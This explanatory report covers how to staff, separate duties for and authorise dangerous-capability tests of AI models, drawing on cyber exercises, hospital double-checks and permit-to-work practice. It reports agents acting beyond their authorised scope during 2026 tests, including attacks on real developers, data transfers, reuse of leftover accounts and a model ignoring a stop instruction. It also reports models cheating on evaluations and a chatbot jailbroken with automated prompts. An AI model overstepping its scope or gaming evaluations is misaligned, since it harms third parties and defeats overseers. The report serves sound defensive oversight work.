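# Staffing and supervising tests that draw out dangerous AI capabilities

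## What these sessions are and what can go wrong in them

In dangerous-capability tests, people try to find out how much harm an AI model could do or help someone else do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers the usual subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. Developers test their own models, sometimes with hired contractors, and governments also run tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, said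 that developers often give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations or people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own case as one of several across the sector. Test staffing had largely been an internal matter, but the disclosures raised public questions about who had been watching the tests and who could have stopped them.

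### Why testers take the protections off

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes several methods. Testers reword prompts, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's output is, and train the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). They also break safeguards and build "scaffolding", which is software that gives the model tools such as internet access and calls it repeatedly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides common practice into prompting a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model for the particular dangerous task. Prompting a helpful-only model is more convenient because developers can use the same model to test many capabilities.

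A released model normally has at least two layers of protection. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, often called classifiers, block dangerous prompts or answers. These protections interfere with measurement because, when a model fails to produce a working attack, the tester cannot tell whether it was unable to or refused. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model has the capability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. A failure proves much less, and almost nothing about the underlying model if a filter caused it.

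The other reason is that safeguards may fail. In spring 2026, AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on models, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, The Indian Express reported. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats a test without safeguards as an estimate of the harm an adversary with unrestricted access could cause. The estimate is rough because testers can't be sure they have drawn out everything the model can do.

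A reduced-safeguard model is one tested without some of the released version's filters or refusal training. How much is missing varies widely. In 2024, AISI asked developers for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access for fine-tuning. For a cyber test in July 2026, AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, but the models kept their alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people want.

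### The working vocabulary of a test

A red-team session is a limited period in which people or programs attack a model, or assign it attacks to carry out, to find harmful behaviour. Within a session, a run is one attempt by the model at one task. Each run produces a transcript, which records the model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where available, reasoning.

Many tests now concern agents, models that use tools and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. An agent can run code, so testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes how the testers' software carries out each tool action inside the sandbox, which limits what the model can reach.

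The scope is the written statement of which targets, actions and networks a test may touch. It is a rule, whereas the sandbox is a technical barrier, so an agent can break the scope without leaving the sandbox. That happened in AISI's July test, where agents stayed inside the sandbox but misused internet access that staff had deliberately granted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls such actions "unsanctioned", meaning that they went beyond the intended scope. A scope can't restrain agents that don't know it, and AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 says that nobody had specifically instructed the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people.

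### Three kinds of session

The oldest and simplest kind of session is an expert questioning a model by hand. The Indian Express describes one at AISI, in a government building in London, where four specialists tried various ways of getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and it declined. In 2024 AISI distinguished two styles of questioning. In one, the expert checks whether the model will help with defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In the other, the expert starts from a broad goal and explores how far the model can take it. In both, the expert reads each answer as it arrives and can stop at any point. Questioning by hand limits coverage, however, and AISI noted that it usually tested each scenario only once.

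When hand-written questions failed in the anthrax session, the four experts used a custom algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a detailed recipe. They had been reading every answer, but now no one could read all the output as it arrived. A session approved for hand-written questions can become an automated one within an afternoon, and its staffing plan has to allow for that.

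Automated batches of agent runs are designed for volume. A common task is "capture the flag", in which the agent must find a piece of data, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. Software can score it because the agent either returns the flag or does not. AISI later moved towards cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the simpler challenges lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network, so the institute built ranges with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

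AISI's July 2026 exercise was modest, with seven models, two ranges and 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI gives no head count, though its account mentions a team running the evaluation and a separate security team. An evaluation team mostly sees scores, with the transcripts available afterwards. People can't read all the transcripts, so they depend on software to choose which ones to open. In the weeks after the incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten minutes each, which is quick for a long agent run, one person would need about 6,700 hours to read them, or nearly four working years.

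In the third kind of session, human participants use the model. These "uplift" studies test whether people with AI assistance do better on a set task than people with existing tools, such as internet search. The participants may be novices or experts, depending on the kind of attacker that worries the testers. They see the model's answers but none of the machinery behind them. The researchers see the finished work, which they or other experts must score. AISI's 2024 account does not say how many participants a study needs. However, each group must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance, so these studies almost certainly involve more people than the other two kinds of session. According to the account, they also need very careful design. Staff have to choose tasks that are harmless in themselves but still informative about misuse, decide how long participants get, and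 check that they are paying attention.

At that time, AISI used the three in stages. It started with automated tests, which took a few days. If a result was worrying, it did more manual work. The most serious cases got full expert red-teaming, and sometimes a human trial, over several weeks.

### Four hazards and the staff each one needs

An agent may act on real systems. This is the main worry in a batch of agent runs, but it hardly arises when an expert types questions to a chatbot without tools, which can only return text. Managing the risk takes people with security and network skills, who decide what the sandbox can reach and can disconnect a machine. It also takes someone who knows the task, because the agent in a cyber test is supposed to attack something, and only someone who knows the task can tell an intended attack from one on a third party. The task author, who wrote the task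 and its intended solution, is best placed to do this. A sandbox can also reveal information to the agent inside it, even if the agent never gets out. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, the person who sets up and launches runs.

Dangerous knowledge may leak from a session. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, and a successful test produces it by design. Examples are the anthrax recipe, the reduced-safeguard model itself, and the prompts that defeated the safeguards. AISI warned in 2024 that evaluators' work could lead to systems more dangerous than the ones they received. It responded mainly by limiting who knew what. It divided staff into groups with named membership lists, gave each group access only to what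 its role required, and used code names for each developer and each pre-deployment exercise. Containing this hazard takes subject experts who can recognise which details are dangerous, and someone to control the access lists. Restricting access to transcripts conflicts with guarding against the first hazard, an agent loose on the internet, which is a reason to have more people reading them.

The material may harm the tester. Someone who spends weeks coaxing a model into planning mass killing or producing abuse has to read the output, as do the people who grade the transcripts and possibly trial participants. AISI's 2024 account of safety and security covered information and systems but not this risk. Managing it requires the skills of a welfare lead or clinician, and a manager who can move people off the work. Security engineers and subject experts don't usually have these skills, and a tester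 may be reluctant to admit distress to the person waiting for the result.

A badly run test may give a false result, and a developer may then release a model because of it. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a tight limit on computing power can do the same. AISI found in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. A score can be too high if the prompts were tuned on the test tasks, or if the model cheated by getting credit without doing the task as intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To prevent such errors, a team needs a second person to check that each task is solvable, someone competent in statistics, and reviewers to read the transcripts behind surprising scores. In 2024 AISI had its experiments and draft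 reports reviewed and approved before it gained access to the model, partly because there is little time for checking close to a release date.

An error in a task's setup can cause a real-world accident as well as a false result, so proofreading tasks matters for safety too. In a number of the July 2026 runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without leaving the scope. AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. It does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, since some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

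### Realism against safety

Most of the conditions that make a test informative also make it dangerous. A real attacker has the open internet, plenty of time and perhaps a way around the safeguards, so a test that withholds these tends to understate what the attacker could achieve. But granting them gives the model more ways to do damage during the test. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum asked that threat simulations balance representative conditions against appropriate safeguards, but it did not say where the balance lies. For cyber tests, AISI had already chosen to allow internet access and disable the classifiers, and it described both choices as common practice in the field.

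Some of that danger did little to improve the measurement. AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools they needed. Narrower access would probably have been enough, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Simulations can also avoid putting live targets at risk. In September 2026 AISI reported how GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and AISI is researching whether models do this. Safer conditions can also slow research. After its own incident, OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models, which led to significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

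The balance also shifts as models become more capable, even if the task, sandbox and staff stay the same. An open internet connection that is tolerable with a weak agent is a serious risk with a strong one. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. It used to allow internet access by default and now requires an active justification each time.

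## Who does what, and which jobs must be kept apart

The usual process for red-teaming generative AI puts no one in charge of safety while the session runs. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, drew on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, and found that most exercises follow four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence. Having no one in that safety role does little harm when the worst result is an offensive paragraph, but testing an agent that can attack a network requires more staff.

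AI organisations have published little about how they divide the work, and their job titles differ. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists an "Attack Planner/Conductor" in its guide to red-teaming, a title that apparently covers both designing and carrying out the attacks. Titles such as operator or safety officer are best read as labels for functions. One person may hold several, and a large laboratory may assign a single one to a whole team. Organisations rarely publish who holds which power, so most of the powers described below are inferred from the work itself.

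### The eight jobs

The task author writes the task, its solution and usually the prompt that states the agent's scope. The author needs to know the field under test well enough to write tasks that are hard for the model but still solvable, and needs some experience of how agents misread instructions. The author can withdraw a faulty task and, during a session, tells the others whether an unexpected attack is part of the task. The author should not be able to widen the scope alone, because a wider scope brings a risk that nobody has accepted.

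The sandbox engineer builds the sandbox and turns the scope into technical limits, such as which machines and networks an agent can reach. This takes skill in network security and familiarity with the agent's tools. The engineer can refuse to open a connection that is not listed in the scope, and can cut one that is already open.

Operators set up and launch the runs, or type the prompts. They need to know the evaluation software and the model's settings, including which safeguards are off. They can start approved runs and stop any run. When an expert questions a chatbot by hand, the expert is usually also the operator.

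The run supervisor is in charge during the session, decides what runs next, keeps track of who is present, and hands over at the end of a shift. The supervisor must know everyone else's job well enough to notice when someone isn't doing it, and can pause the work. When the nature of a session changes, as it did in AISI's anthrax session once the experts started using automated prompts, the supervisor has to decide whether the original approval still applies.

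The safety officer watches for danger and may stop the session, much like the range safety officer at a weapons test. Safety officers need enough technical knowledge to follow what an agent is doing, but their independence matters more. They should have no stake in the test result, so they should not write tasks, launch runs or grade them, and their manager should not be the person waiting for the score.

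A subject expert, or grader, judges whether the model's output would work in the real world. A microbiologist can tell a dangerous protocol from one that only looks plausible, which a software engineer generally can't. When software scores the output, the grader checks surprising results. Graders can withhold a score they don't trust. They should also be able to restrict who sees a dangerous answer, a power that overlaps with those of a laboratory biosafety officer.

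The responder is on call, receives alerts and acts on them. Responders need to know how to disconnect a machine, how to preserve the records and whom to call, and they must be able to do this without first finding the operator. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July 2026, during what the institute considered a routine evaluation. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

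The approver is the senior person who accepts the risk of a session before it starts or restarts. Approvers must understand what the agent could reach and what the worst credible outcome is, but they don't need to know how to configure a sandbox. They can refuse a session, attach conditions or withdraw their approval, and only they can widen the scope.

### Which pairs to separate

Two problems arise when one person holds two of these jobs. People tend to repeat their mistakes when they check their own work, and people with something to gain from a session judge its dangers less strictly. The table covers eight pairs of jobs and includes two duties, checking the sandbox and checking the task, that any suitable colleague can take on.

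| Keep apart | What goes wrong if one person does both | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and safety officer | The operator is busy and wants the run to finish, so warning signs go unseen or seem harmless | Conflict of interest, divided attention |
| Run supervisor and safety officer | The person who answers for the timetable decides whether to lose a day by stopping | Conflict of interest |
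| Run supervisor and approver | The person who needs the session accepts its risk | Conflict of interest |
| Approver and safety officer | Stopping the session means admitting that the approval was a mistake | Conflict of interest |
| Sandbox engineer and sandbox checker | The builder tests the openings they thought of and overlooks the same ones twice | Repeated error |
| Task author and task checker | The author knows what the prompt should say and reads it that way | Repeated error |
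| Task author and grader | The author looks for the expected solution and has a reason to defend a faulty task | Repeated error, conflict of interest |
| Operator and responder | An alert goes to the person most likely to think the run is normal | Repeated error, conflict of interest |

AI organisations have documented few of these separations. One is AISI's separate security team, which helped in the July incident, though the evaluation team might have caught the transfers anyway. The rest of the table is inference, but the incident gives some support to the row on checking tasks. According to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report listed the missing instruction about the open internet as one of five possible factors. A colleague reading the prompt for the first time might have asked about it, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

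Separation also makes some jobs harder, mainly the safety officer's. Someone who took no part in designing a test knows less about it, and may stop a harmless run or let a harmful one continue. A reasonable compromise is for the safety officer to attend the planning and ask questions, but hold no job whose success depends on the result.

### The white cell in cyber exercises

Organisers of cyber exercises had to solve a similar problem with human attackers. In many military and civil exercises, a red team attacks, a blue team defends, and a white team, or white cell, controls the exercise. NIST's glossary of security terms describes the white team as the referee. It helps set the rules beforehand, enforces them during play, and settles what counts as a success. Some exercises divide the work further. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises a large annual exercise called Locked Shields,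 in which a separate green team builds and maintains the networks the other teams use.

The control group has another job when tests run on live systems. Under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks with simulated attacks, the bank's defenders are not told about the test, so that they react realistically. A small control group inside the bank does know, and its leader can halt the test if real damage looks likely. Because this group can see what both the testers and the defenders are doing, it can also tell a simulated attack from a genuine one that occurs during the test.

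In an AI test the model takes the red team's place, and there may be no blue team at all. The operator works closely with the model, often trying to make it perform better, and the white cell's duties fall to the run supervisor and safety officer. The main difference is that human attackers have read the rules, face consequences for breaking them and will stop when the referee tells them to. An agent may do none of these things, so the run supervisor and safety officer need direct control over its machines and connections. A white cell also has to keep the exercise on schedule, which can conflict with safety. That is a good reason to make someone other than the run supervisor responsible for safety.

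### How the EU Code divides responsibility

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice divides responsibilities in a similar way at more senior levels of the organisation. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

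Companies that sign up agree to allocate four responsibilities for "systemic risk", which means large-scale risk from the most capable models:

- Oversight means overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk. It goes to a committee of the board or a similar independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. It goes to executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, and they pass parts of it down to operational managers.
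- Support and monitoring includes carrying out the risk assessments. It goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether all this is adequate. It goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

A company can choose another allocation that suits its structure, but this one counts as meeting the requirement. Its one explicit ban on combining jobs is that the executive for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other business that may produce the risk. The Code allows the owner of a risk to have a commercial interest in taking it, and relies on a second executive without that interest. By the same logic, a head of research could reasonably approve a test session, provided that the safety officer reports to someone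 else. The rules for smaller firms are lighter. A single board member can hold oversight, the board can review the risk process itself in place of an auditor, and the provision for these firms does not repeat the ban on combining jobs.

The Code's requirements for evaluation teams are mostly about competence. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The European Commission text lists three indications of this: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Teams should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, under security measures suited to that access. They should have enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most" risks and methods. Developers must provide "adequate staffing", but the Code sets no number, and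 a developer that hires independent evaluators may rely on their assurance that they have enough people. The appendix on evaluation teams does not mention an operator, a safety officer or anyone with the power to stop a run. A company could arguably satisfy it with one well-qualified researcher who launches, watches and grades the same runs.

Short deadlines make it harder for a team to divide the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with five days and a fixed release date will be tempted to let whoever wrote the task also run it and score it, because handing work to someone else takes time.

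### The arithmetic of a second person

Several rows of the table amount to a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act. The rule can prevent deliberate misuse, since a wrongdoer would need an accomplice. This matters when testers have a reduced-safeguard model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a real cyberattack. They describe protections from other industries, including separation of duties, access limited to what each role requires, and temporary accounts that are disabled automatically.

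The more common purpose is to catch honest mistakes, and here the benefit depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose that each checker misses an error with probability p, and that their misses have a correlation of r. A value of 0 means that one checker's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and a value of 1 means that they always miss the same things. The probability that both miss an error is then

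p² + r·p(1−p).

The p² term is the probability that two independent checkers both miss an error, and the rest is the extra risk from shared blind spots. With p = 0.1, one checker misses 10% of errors. Two independent checkers both miss only 1%, but with r = 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, which means the second checker misses 55% of the errors that the first one missed.

Correlation matters more as the checkers get better. If p is 0.01, two independent checkers together miss 1 error in 10,000, but with a correlation of 0.5 they miss about 50. A second checker can even make things worse if each relaxes because the other is there. If this doubles p from 0.1 to 0.2 and r is 0.5, the two together miss 12% of errors, compared with 10% for one careful person working alone.

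### What hospitals have learned about double-checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, which makes hospitals a good place to test the rule. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 relevant studies and rated only three as good. Two of those three compared error rates, and one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking. No study in the review measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that two checkers did better than one.

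The largest randomised trial in the review, by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Two wards switched between single and double checks in opposite orders, and the third double-checked throughout. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks to 2.12 with double checks, so the second nurse stopped about 29% of the errors that would have happened with one. The formula for independent checkers with p = 0.1 gives 90%. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that Kruse's team questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. The figures are also uncertain because, as Koyama and colleagues noted, errors declined on every ward during the trial and some kinds came to light only if staff reported them.

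Modic and colleagues randomised five hospital units in 2016 and followed 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking appeared to lower the odds of an error by 28%, but the effect lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. They also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checking group and from medical records in the other group, which favoured double-checking. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Those told to double-check caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks, and a wrong drug 100% of the time, compared with 54%. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with one than the other.

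The most favourable result came from a good-quality observational study of 1,058 doses in Finland, in which double-checking was associated with less than half the odds of an error. The checks were not assigned at random, so the nurses or patients involved may have differed in other ways.

These weak results may reflect how nurses carry out the checks. At a children's hospital in Sydney, policy required an independent check for most medicines, meaning that neither nurse told the other what to expect. Observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses that required one, and saw an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%. For more than 90%, one nurse had "primed" the other by sharing details first. Errors were about as common with a check as without one, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. For medicines where the check was optional, the rate was 29 per 100 when nurses chose to do it and 37 when they did not.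 The optional group contained lower-risk medicines and the comparison was not randomised, but people may well pay more attention to a check they choose to do than to one they are required to do.

Other studies found nurses skipping the steps that take the most thought. In one that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses followed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the primed checks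 "performative at best". One nurse said that a dose that was right on Wednesday was still right today. AISI made much the same mistake when it carried over its judgement about internet access from weaker models to stronger ones.

A difference in rank can also spoil a check. A junior nurse might not correct a senior one, and the same could easily happen when a new engineer checks a sandbox that a famous researcher built.

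The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, replied to the Koyama review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. The reply accepts that good studies are scarce but still supports the judicious use of independent checks. That position fits the arithmetic, and it probably suits AI testing better than hospital wards. A nurse may need dozens of checks in a shift, at several minutes each, whereas a test team can use a second person for only a few decisions, such as opening a network connection or launching a large batch of runs.

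To keep r low, the checker should work from the written scope and the actual settings, without the builder's explanation, and write down any findings before the two talk. Software can help because it isn't influenced by a colleague's assumptions. In a study of 12 rural hospitals included in the Koyama review, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 4 of 12 where staff scanned bar codes. Those numbers are too small to be conclusive, but an automated test of a sandbox's connections is easy to add to a human check.

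### A team of three

An obvious objection is that small teams can't fill eight posts. Charnock and colleagues make a related point about large developers, whose staff may lack the time or experience to put safeguards around outside evaluators. But the eight jobs do not need eight people. Three can cover them and still keep every pair in the table apart:

| Person | Jobs | Work they check |
|---|---|---|
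| A | Task author, sandbox engineer, operator, run supervisor | None |
| B | Approver, grader | A's task and prompt |
| C | Safety officer, responder | A's sandbox |

Person A builds and runs the test, B decides whether it may go ahead and what the results mean, and C watches the test and responds to problems. C also checks the sandbox beforehand, so the person who may have to disconnect it has already seen how it works. The arrangement depends on all three keeping to their roles during preparation. If C helps A finish the sandbox because a deadline is close, nobody is left to check it.

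This arrangement has substantial drawbacks. A needs to be competent in both the subject and network security, and a misunderstanding about the scope can affect both the task and the sandbox. The person at the keyboard is also the only person in charge of the session. B approves the session in order to get a result and then judges that result, which is a conflict, though a milder one than those in the table. Unless B is an expert in the subject, the team should keep to tasks that software can score, or borrow a grader. Three colleagues who share an office and a deadline will also tend to share assumptions, which raises r. Where possible, a senior manager from another department or an outside assessor should take over B's approval.

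The biggest loss is in the hours the team can cover. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. With only one C, the team has at most 40 hours a week for live runs and has to end them whenever C goes home. This hardly restricts an expert questioning a chatbot without tools, but it rules out overnight runs by agents with internet access. The team would have to shorten those runs or disconnect the agents from the internet.

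## Approving a session and checking it before it starts

Chemical plants, oil platforms and power stations have long used permits-to-work to decide whether a dangerous job may begin. A permit-to-work is a written, time-limited authorisation issued by someone other than the people who will do the job. Since the incidents of summer 2026, AI organisations have published some of the checks they make before a test, but much less about who gives permission. A permit would help with this, because somebody has to sign for each check.

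### From request to hand-back

The main British reference is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator. Most jobs don't need a permit. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* gives welding, entering a vessel and cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances as examples of work that may need one. By the same reasoning, an expert questioning a chatbot that has no tools could work from ordinary instructions, while a batch of agent runs with a reduced-safeguard model would need a permit. The AI equivalents below are inferences from the physical procedure.

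The permit process starts with a request describing the job, the place and the equipment. For an AI test, the run supervisor would name the exact model version, the safeguards it lacks, the task and the number of runs. A responsible person then assesses the hazards. HSE warns that a permit does not replace this assessment. In an AI test, someone has to redo the assessment for each new model.

Isolation means cutting the equipment off from anything that could hurt the workers, for example by closing valves or disconnecting the power. A sandbox engineer similarly closes every connection that the scope doesn't list. Someone else then checks the work. The IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) Safety Centre defines verification as a second, independent check of a document or isolation. In Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work Flow Chart (subsidiary permit to work)* (2025), the issuing officer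 must confirm that authorised colleagues have signed a supporting document as both "Prepared" and "Checked". An AI test needs at least two such checks, one of the sandbox and one of the task.

Queensland Hydro's *Permit to Work Procedure* (2025) has the authoriser and the permit holder verify the site conditions together when the permit is issued. They check for other jobs that might interfere, confirm any "hold points" or stages that need separate authorisation, and make sure they both understand the risks. The holder then signs to accept responsibility for the work. In an AI test, the approver and the run supervisor would go through the scope and the actual settings together. They would also check what else is running, because agents in separate runs can affect each other if they share a machine or an online service.

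Permits expire, and the IChemE Safety Centre gives the example of high-risk work where a permit lasts up to 12 hours or until the end of the shift. Nobody may then continue until someone reissues it. AISI's agents acted out of scope between Saturday 25 July and 28 July 2026. A 12-hour permit would have lapsed at least four times in that period, and each renewal would have given someone a reason to look at the transcripts, though they might still have renewed it without looking.

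If a job outlasts the shift, HSE wants the workers to leave it in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. For an AI test, the outgoing run supervisor would go through the live runs, open connections and unresolved alerts with the incoming one. In Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work*, both parties sign a hand-back when the job is done, and someone cancels the permit once the area is safe again. To close an AI test, the team would have to end every run, shut down the machines, revoke the passwords and keys, and store the transcripts.

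### Locks and tags

Isolation fails if someone restores the power while a colleague is still inside the machine. The usual protection is lockout-tagout, in which a worker switches off the energy source, locks the switch or valve with a personal padlock, and keeps the key. A tag on the lock identifies the worker and warns others to leave it alone. When several people work on the same machine, each adds a lock, so nobody can restart it until the last person has finished. Hydro Tasmania's *Permit to Work Flow Chart (single permit to work)* (2025) shows a version for groups, in which workers lock on to a shared isolation board as they enter the site and lock off as they leave.

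The American lockout-tagout rules include two steps that are easy to forget. Workers must release any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe, and verify that the isolation worked, often by trying to start the machine.

All of this has a rough equivalent in an AI test. Blocking the network connection is like fitting a lock, while a prompt telling the agent to stay off the internet is only a tag. Accounts, passwords and files left over from earlier runs are like stored energy. In AISI's July test, one agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. Trying the switch is like attempting a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox to confirm that it fails.

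Someone has to open a padlock in person, with a key or a bolt cutter, but an administrator can undo a software lock by changing a network setting from another building without anyone noticing. The model being tested may also look for flaws in the lock, which a pump cannot do. A software lock therefore needs fresh checks, and the operator should not be able to open it alone.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Most of the physical evidence was at the bottom of the sea or burnt, so he worked out the most likely cause from testimony, records and tests.

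The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. During the day, workers had shut down pump A for maintenance. Under a separate permit, contractors had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing and fitted a metal plate over the open pipe. They couldn't refit the valve before the end of the shift, so they suspended their permit until the next day. The two permits did not refer to each other, and staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room. Nobody mentioned the missing valve at the shift handover.

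At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. Without either pump the platform risked losing its main power supply, so the night shift set about starting pump A. They knew about the maintenance permit and that the overhaul had barely begun, so the pump seemed usable. Condensate leaked around the plate and exploded at about 22:00.

Piper Alpha had a written permit procedure, but Cullen found that staff regularly departed from it and that senior managers took the absence of complaints as a sign that it was working. They had already had a warning in September 1987, when a worker died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in permits and handovers. Cullen recommended that operators lock and tag isolation valves and display permits where staff can see which equipment is out of use. Failures in the permit system explain the leak but only part of the death toll, because fire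 protection and evacuation also failed and connected pipelines kept feeding the fire.

An AI test could fail in a similar way. Suppose an engineer opens a sandbox's internet connection in the afternoon to install some tools and goes home before finishing. The evening operator has a valid permit for a different batch of runs on the same machine, and that permit lists the sandbox as closed. Both people have followed their own paperwork, but neither permit refers to the other. HSE's advice to link related permits and display them together would help, and software can easily block a run while another permit is open on the same machine.

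### The checks Anthropic published in August 2026

The most specific list of checks for AI tests is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The company asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the list, and said that it follows the same practices internally. Besides monitoring during the runs, the practices are:

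- By default, cyber evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model's own programming interface, and the access keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
- Evaluators verify this configuration before every evaluation begins.
- Before the runs, evaluators have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise this closely and instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access during the exercise and ideally sits inside a second one.
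- Evaluators confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. It does so with instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoids claims such as "You do not have internet access".

The list responds to what went wrong in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. A third-party evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

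Anthropic thinks the false statement itself may have led the models to explain away signs of the real internet, because they believed that everything was simulated. An instruction avoids this problem because it still applies when the sandbox is faulty, but a model can disobey it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*.

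Having the model test its own sandbox is useful but can make the sandbox seem more secure than it is. If a model makes n independent attempts to get out and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failed attempts, the rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean around 30 escapes in 1,000 runs if the model tried every time. This figure is pessimistic, because in an ordinary run the model has a different goal and may never try. It still supports Anthropic's advice to test "at length" when an evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs. The testing is itself a hazardous session and should have its own permit.

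AISI has set a stricter standard than Anthropic for checking tasks. It is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, whereas Anthropic asks only that they be solvable in principle. A task that is solvable in principle might be solvable only by leaving the scope, and an agent that works this out has a reason to leave it. The surest check is for a colleague to solve the task using the same prompt and tools that the agent will have.

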